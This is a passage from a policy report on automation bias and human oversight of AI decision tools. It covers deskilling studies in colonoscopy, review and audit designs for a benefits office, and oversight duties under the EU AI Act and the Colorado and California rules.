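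*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this a contested first signal, and the objections are substantial. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The number of colonoscopies rose mainly because Poland's screening programme was suspended, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent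 inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

The detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI was introduced. Either the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

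| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only change clearly greater than chance was the less experienced doctors' gain while they used the AI. These doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result, if real, may be a temporary effect that fades once the AI is gone.

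### Does regular unaided work preserve skill?

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend "AI-off practice", meaning regular periods of work or simulation without the AI. The Polish centres were already doing something close to this. They switched the AI on or off according to the date, and doctors performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it after its introduction. This did not prevent a decline in the doctors' skill, if one really occurred, though the decline might have been greater without the practice. If there was no decline, the study gives no evidence that they needed the practice. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

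The Norwegian doctors had less unaided practice because they used the AI throughout the middle phase, and they showed no loss afterwards. A proper test, which neither study ran, would randomly assign reviewers to different amounts of unaided work and compare their unaided accuracy months later.

The case for practice is stronger when people would otherwise stop using a skill altogether. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that longer breaks generally lead to greater skill loss, but that the speed of the loss varies widely. Emergency airway skills decline within four to six months of training, while skill at inserting a dialysis catheter lasts more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay* finds that simulators slow the loss when surgeons have few patients. Aviation guidance quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated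 Marine Navigation Systems* recommends regular manual flying. The guidance followed the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, to which a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude had contributed. These sources do not show how many files an officer should judge alone to stay competent.

New reviewers may need unaided work more than experienced ones, because they haven't yet learned the skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted use of an AI tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help did worse and gave up more often when they then worked without it. Some of this could be annoyance at losing the help. Still, an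 office that already uses AI should probably have new hires decide claims without it first.

### Choosing which cases get fuller review

Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a year, the AI is wrong on 200 of them, and evidence-first review has the same effects as before. The office could apply it to every claim or to a fifth of them. The table is based on the assumptions that high-stakes claims have the same error rate as the rest and that half of the AI's errors are among the 2,000 claims on which it is least confident.

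| Claims that get evidence-first review | Extra errors caught | Added false overrides | Review cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 40 | 98 | €500 |
| 2,000 with the highest stakes | 8 | 20 | €500 |
| 2,000 where the AI is least confident | 20 | 19 | €200 |
| 2,000 at random | 8 | 20 | €500 |

Reviewing the outputs in which the AI is least confident catches the most errors for a given amount of review effort, but it misses the errors the AI makes with high confidence, which can be numerous. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident contained about 111 of its errors, and the other 1,638 contained about 125. A reviewer who checked only the uncertain sentences would have missed more than half of the errors.

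Confident errors may also be the ones an office most needs to find, because they tend to repeat. The AI's confidence comes from the same data and model as its answer, so whatever makes the answer wrong can also make the confidence wrong. A well-forged payslip looks like an ordinary one, and software that applies last year's income limit will do so without flagging any uncertainty.

Selecting high-stakes claims for review catches no more errors here than selecting claims at random, but each error caught matters more. If a wrong decision on these claims does five times the usual harm, catching 8 errors prevents as much harm as catching 40 ordinary ones. The office should define the stakes without using the AI's output, for instance by the sum involved or whether a household has children. Reviewers may already be careful with such cases, as the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study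 seemed to be with critical findings, so there may be less to gain.

### What a random share measures

Random selection is a poor way to catch errors, but it provides information that the other rules can't. When officers answer first on a random share of claims, the office gets a representative record of their unaided judgements and of how often they disagree with the AI. If auditors then verify the outcomes of the same claims, the office can calculate the AI's error rate and the officers' unaided accuracy, and see what the officers did with each disagreement.

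van de Sande and colleagues likewise want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. One figure can't stand in for the other. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's performance on logic puzzles while they used AI overestimated how well they did later without it.

If the auditors also verify a random sample of AI-first claims, the office has a small trial of its own and can measure the gain in detection and the added false overrides directly, instead of relying on an experiment with radiologists or crowdworkers.

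With 400 verified claims, the office would know an unaided accuracy of 85% to within about 3.5 points. But at a 2% error rate, those claims would contain only about eight AI errors, too few to measure reliably how often reviewers catch them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 40% to 60%, the office would need about 95 AI errors under each workflow, which means verifying about 4,700 claims per workflow. Planted test cases could supply those errors much sooner.

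The office can track disagreement rates without verifying any claims, but they reveal only large changes in the AI's error rate. If officers are right on 85% of claims and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, disagreement rises only from 16.4% to 17.8% when the AI's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The office would probably not notice this increase in 1,000 claims.

Mixing workflows may also increase overreliance. Swaroop and colleagues gave one group a random mix of no advice, AI-first and evidence-first puzzles. Without timers, this group accepted more poor suggestions on its AI-first puzzles than people who always saw the AI's answer first, but the difference disappeared when timers were added. The effect may not carry over to an office, which would not withhold the recommendation entirely, but the office should check whether overreliance rises on the remaining AI-first claims.

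The office can combine the rules by using evidence-first review for high-stakes and uncertain claims and for a random 5% of the rest. In the example, if the 2,000 least confident claims all get fuller review, a random 5% of the other 8,000 would contain about five of the 100 confident errors. Five errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but if auditors traced three of them to the same misread form, the office could correct the software and reopen every claim that used that form.

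## What the EU AI Act and other laws ask for

Whether the EU's AI Act requires evidence-first review or ground-truth audits depends on how regulators and courts read its general wording. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the benefits office were in the EU, it would be a deployer, and its software would count as high-risk, the category with the strictest rules short of a ban.

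### The text of Article 14

Article 14 is aimed at providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The parts that bear most on the two methods are these:

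| Provision | What the text requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Reviewers can understand the system's limits and detect malfunctions | Whether anyone has to measure the error rate |
| 14(4)(b) | Reviewers can remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness has to reduce overreliance |
| 14(4)(d) | Reviewers can disregard, override or reverse an output | Whether they have the facts to know when they should |
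| 14(5) | Two competent people separately verify a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it | Whether they study the images before seeing the system's match |

The duties in 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The most specific duty is the two-person rule in 14(5), which covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing a face on a street camera with a database. The word "separately" suggests that the second person can't just endorse the first one's answer, but both may start from the match the system proposed. Three FBI examiners agreed on the wrong match in the Mayfield fingerprint case, so requiring two people is weak protection on its own.

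In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention, EU or national lawmakers can also lift the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate.

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 14, but the Omnibus postponed its application. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. The deployer's duties in Article 26 are postponed to the same dates, because the delay covers the first three sections of the high-risk chapter, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force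 and application*.

The European Union says delays in technical standards are one reason for the changes. The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Whether the monitoring duties require an audit

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system according to those instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must report it and suspend use.

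This text does not mention random samples or verified outcomes. A benefits office could count complaints and overrides and plausibly claim to be monitoring, though neither count gives a reliable error rate. The duty to suspend may even discourage audits, because it begins when the deployer has reason to suspect a problem, and an office that never checks its decisions will seldom have reason to suspect one.

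The provider's instructions could change this, because deployers have to follow them. If a provider told its customers to record a judgement before opening the recommendation, or to verify 200 random decisions every quarter, that method would become a legal duty for every office that used the product. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, but this seems to cover how they carry out the provider's measures, not whether they do. Providers have little commercial reason to write such instructions, since these would make their product slower and more expensive to use than a competitor's.

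Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is long enough to check a household's income against an employer's records, but too short to check a screening result against a cancer that appears two years later. The duty also covers only logs that the system generates, so a reviewer's first judgement recorded on paper or in separate software could fall outside it.

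Article 72 offers better support for audits. It requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, and to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight in Article 14. A provider probably cannot evaluate whether people oversee its system effectively without knowing how many of its errors they catch, which requires someone to establish which outputs were wrong. The provider's technical documentation must also state the system's expected accuracy, which can be checked in use only against verified outcomes.

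This is still an inference from a general duty, because Article 72 doesn't prescribe a sample, a verification method or a frequency. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan. That guidance would be a natural place to specify these details.

It is also unclear when Article 72 takes practical effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* records it as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. But Article 72 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which of those systems are high-risk don't apply until August 2028, so it can have little effect before then.

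### Two readings of "effectively"

On the narrow reading, Article 14(4)(b) only requires the provider to make it possible for reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A page in the manual and a reminder on the login screen would be enough. The wording supports this reading, and so does the provider's limited control over how a customer runs its office. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as merely a duty to notify. In the simulated life-support experiment, a warning alone did not work for most of the students.

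Laux and Ruschemeier favor a stricter reading of Article 14. Because it requires oversight to be effective, they argue that oversight measures must make automation bias less likely, and that the requirement is meaningless unless someone assesses whether they do.

The power to override an output doesn't much help a reviewer who can't tell when the output is wrong. Effective oversight therefore arguably requires access to case facts that don't come from the AI. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had such access when the risk scores they were shown were wrong, but a decision-maker who reads only an AI summary does not.

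However, an office that shows its officers the recommendation first, with the payslips one click away, still gives them independent access to the facts. To read the law as also requiring evidence-first review, one would have to show that seeing the recommendation first makes oversight ineffective, and the trials with doctors don't show that. The demanding reading therefore supports a right to the raw case materials and some measurement of results, but not a particular sequence of screens.

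The Act does refer to a "previously completed human assessment" in one exemption. Article 6(3) lets a provider classify certain systems as not high-risk, including some that are not meant to replace or influence such an assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system meant only to support them, and that providers assess themselves without a regulator checking first. The doctors who gave up correct first answers about heart sounds are evidence for the first objection.

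### Legislating against a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They find little in its legislative history to explain why it names only that one, and they identify several problems with the choice.

One criticism is that Article 14 puts the duty to address automation bias on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and how accountable reviewers are for their decisions, all of which affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "competence" and "support" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, which would give deployers a similar duty. They call this interpretation plausible, not settled.

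The Act also warns only against trusting the AI too much. A provider worried about liability could design its software to make reviewers doubt every output, which would lead to more false overrides, such as an officer rejecting a valid claim that the AI had correctly approved. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislator may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in charge.

Enforcement is even harder. A family whose claim the office wrongly refused might argue that the officer simply followed the AI. A single decision rarely proves this, because the officer might have made the same mistake unaided. Proving a bias usually takes many decisions, and re-enacting an office's process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions. Such an expert would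 look for figures like Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per refusal.

Stored first judgements would make the family's case much easier to decide. If the log showed that the officer entered "grant" and switched after seeing the AI's "refuse", the family would have direct evidence that the AI changed the outcome. The switch would not prove bias, since deferring to a system that is usually right can be reasonable. If the officer's first entry was "refuse", the AI's recommendation probably didn't cause the refusal.

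A court may also lack a correct answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider of hiring software promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the provider's test, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that court judgments have no standard of correctness outside the legal process. A general duty to audit against verified outcomes would therefore work much better for decisions based on income limits than for hiring shortlists or court verdicts.

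EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the SCHUFA case, about a German credit score, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the score, even though a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. An officer's recorded first judgement would also be useful evidence of whether a decision was automated in the GDPR's sense.

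### The Spanish guide and the draft standard

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14 in December 2025. For the clause on automation bias, the guide lists two measures, training and a "forced error mode" that tests how far users trust the system. The forced error mode is close to a planted test case. The list does not include an evidence-first order or a random check of past decisions.

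Part of the guide still supports audits. In its example of a system that grants aid to families, the staff responsible should learn how accurately the system predicted the social exclusion that later occurred, which requires following up on what happened to the families. The guide also states that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding its verification should be. An office that can't have officers read every file could cite this as a reason to audit instead.

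AESIA also points to prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which was still a draft when the guide appeared. Such standards are voluntary, but once the EU formally recognises one, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The final wording could therefore influence products more than any guide. As a draft, the standard can't oblige anyone to use either method.

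Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. On today's evidence, a provider subject to such a clause would have more reason to test whether reviewers catch errors than to impose a fixed order of review. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators will want to require something so costly.

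### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's rules are more specific about what counts as evidence of human judgement. The state's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions such as hiring. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026. The rules presume that a tool influenced the result if it scores, ranks or recommends a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision.

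The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews the candidates and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

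An evidence-first record is an obvious candidate for such evidence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an earlier draft published in August, offered two versions of the test. One listed, as an example of rebuttal evidence, an independent judgement that the decision-maker recorded before the output was available. The other relied on independent review of substantial information, along with authority and expertise. The adopted wording that Staney quotes is mostly closer to the second version. A time-stamped first judgement should still help under that wording, because it shows that the manager reached a view from other information. However, a bare "yes" would not show how much the manager had read.

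The record can also count against the employer. If the manager entered "reject" and changed it to "interview" after seeing a high score, the log is evidence that the score influenced the decision, as the rules presume. An employer could avoid the presumption by treating the first judgement as final and revealing the score only afterwards, but then the manager could never use the score to correct a mistake.

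Under the rules, a decision that went against the AI also counts as evidence of independence, whether or not the decision was right. A manager who overrules good recommendations will look more independent than one who agrees with them after careful work. This test is reasonable for deciding which tools the law covers, but an overseer who used it to measure quality would be rewarding false overrides.

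Rejected candidates can also ask for a human review. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the reviewer must consider relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The adopted rules add that AI "may not assist" in this review, as Staney reports. Of the provisions discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a reviewer to judge from the raw case materials. But it applies only after a rejection, on request and where commercially reasonable, and the text doesn't stop the reviewer from seeing the AI's output first. If candidates request reviews as rarely as patients appeal insurance refusals, most errors will never be reviewed this way.

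The law also excludes tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review, according to the Colorado Department of Law. The presumption might therefore not apply to a tool like the UK's asylum summariser, even though a summary can shape a decision as much as a score can.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce it. California's separate privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

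### Corroboration in California

California's Senate Bill 947 deals with a narrower set of decisions. It calls for human corroboration of some automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. The Colorado presumption, by contrast, lets employers rely on a score as long as they accept the duties that follow.

Corroborating a conclusion differs from judging a case. A manager who first sees the AI's conclusion, "dismiss," may search the personnel file for misconduct, much as the FBI examiner found features in the Madrid print after seeing Mayfield's. A manager who reads the file first has to decide whether there was misconduct at all. Corroboration will protect workers better if the manager also has to look for evidence against the AI's conclusion, and if some of the evidence comes from outside the software, because a second printout of the same attendance data would corroborate very little.

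### Can a law demand a method with such mixed results?

In EU law, a proportionate measure has to be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive compared with the benefit. A general duty to use evidence-first review would be hard to justify as suitable, because the trials with doctors found no clear gain in final accuracy. Catching each extra error could also be expensive.

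The narrow reading requires only a warning, which takes almost no effort to give but is poorly suited to the aim of preventing harm if it barely changes what reviewers do.

Legislators sometimes require a burdensome procedure without trial evidence that it works. They did so with the two-person rule for biometric identification, though they limited it to one technology and allowed exceptions. A similarly limited duty for reviewers to judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation could be defensible, for example where a wrong refusal is very harmful and reviewers have been confirming recommendations without opening the file. Legislators would still need to specify how disagreements between the reviewer and the AI are resolved, since the trials suggest that a first judgement achieves little if the same reviewer then makes the final decision alone.

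Cost estimates would make these choices easier to defend. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The Chamber represents those businesses and wanted a narrower presumption and at least another year to comply. The objection is still fair, though a useful analysis would also have to count the harm from wrong decisions that the rules might prevent.

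A duty to measure results is easier to justify than a duty to follow one workflow, because it lets an office choose any workflow that catches enough errors. But an audit can also be disproportionate. The $370,000 audit estimated earlier would be out of all proportion for an office that decides 2,000 claims a year.

Offices could share the burden through Article 72, which requires the provider to monitor its system across all its customers. If 20 small offices of similar size each verified 40 random claims, the provider would have 800 results, enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within about one percentage point. At the same cost per claim, this would cost about $20,000 per office. The pooled figure would describe the software but give little information about the reviewers in any one office, so each office would still need planted test cases.
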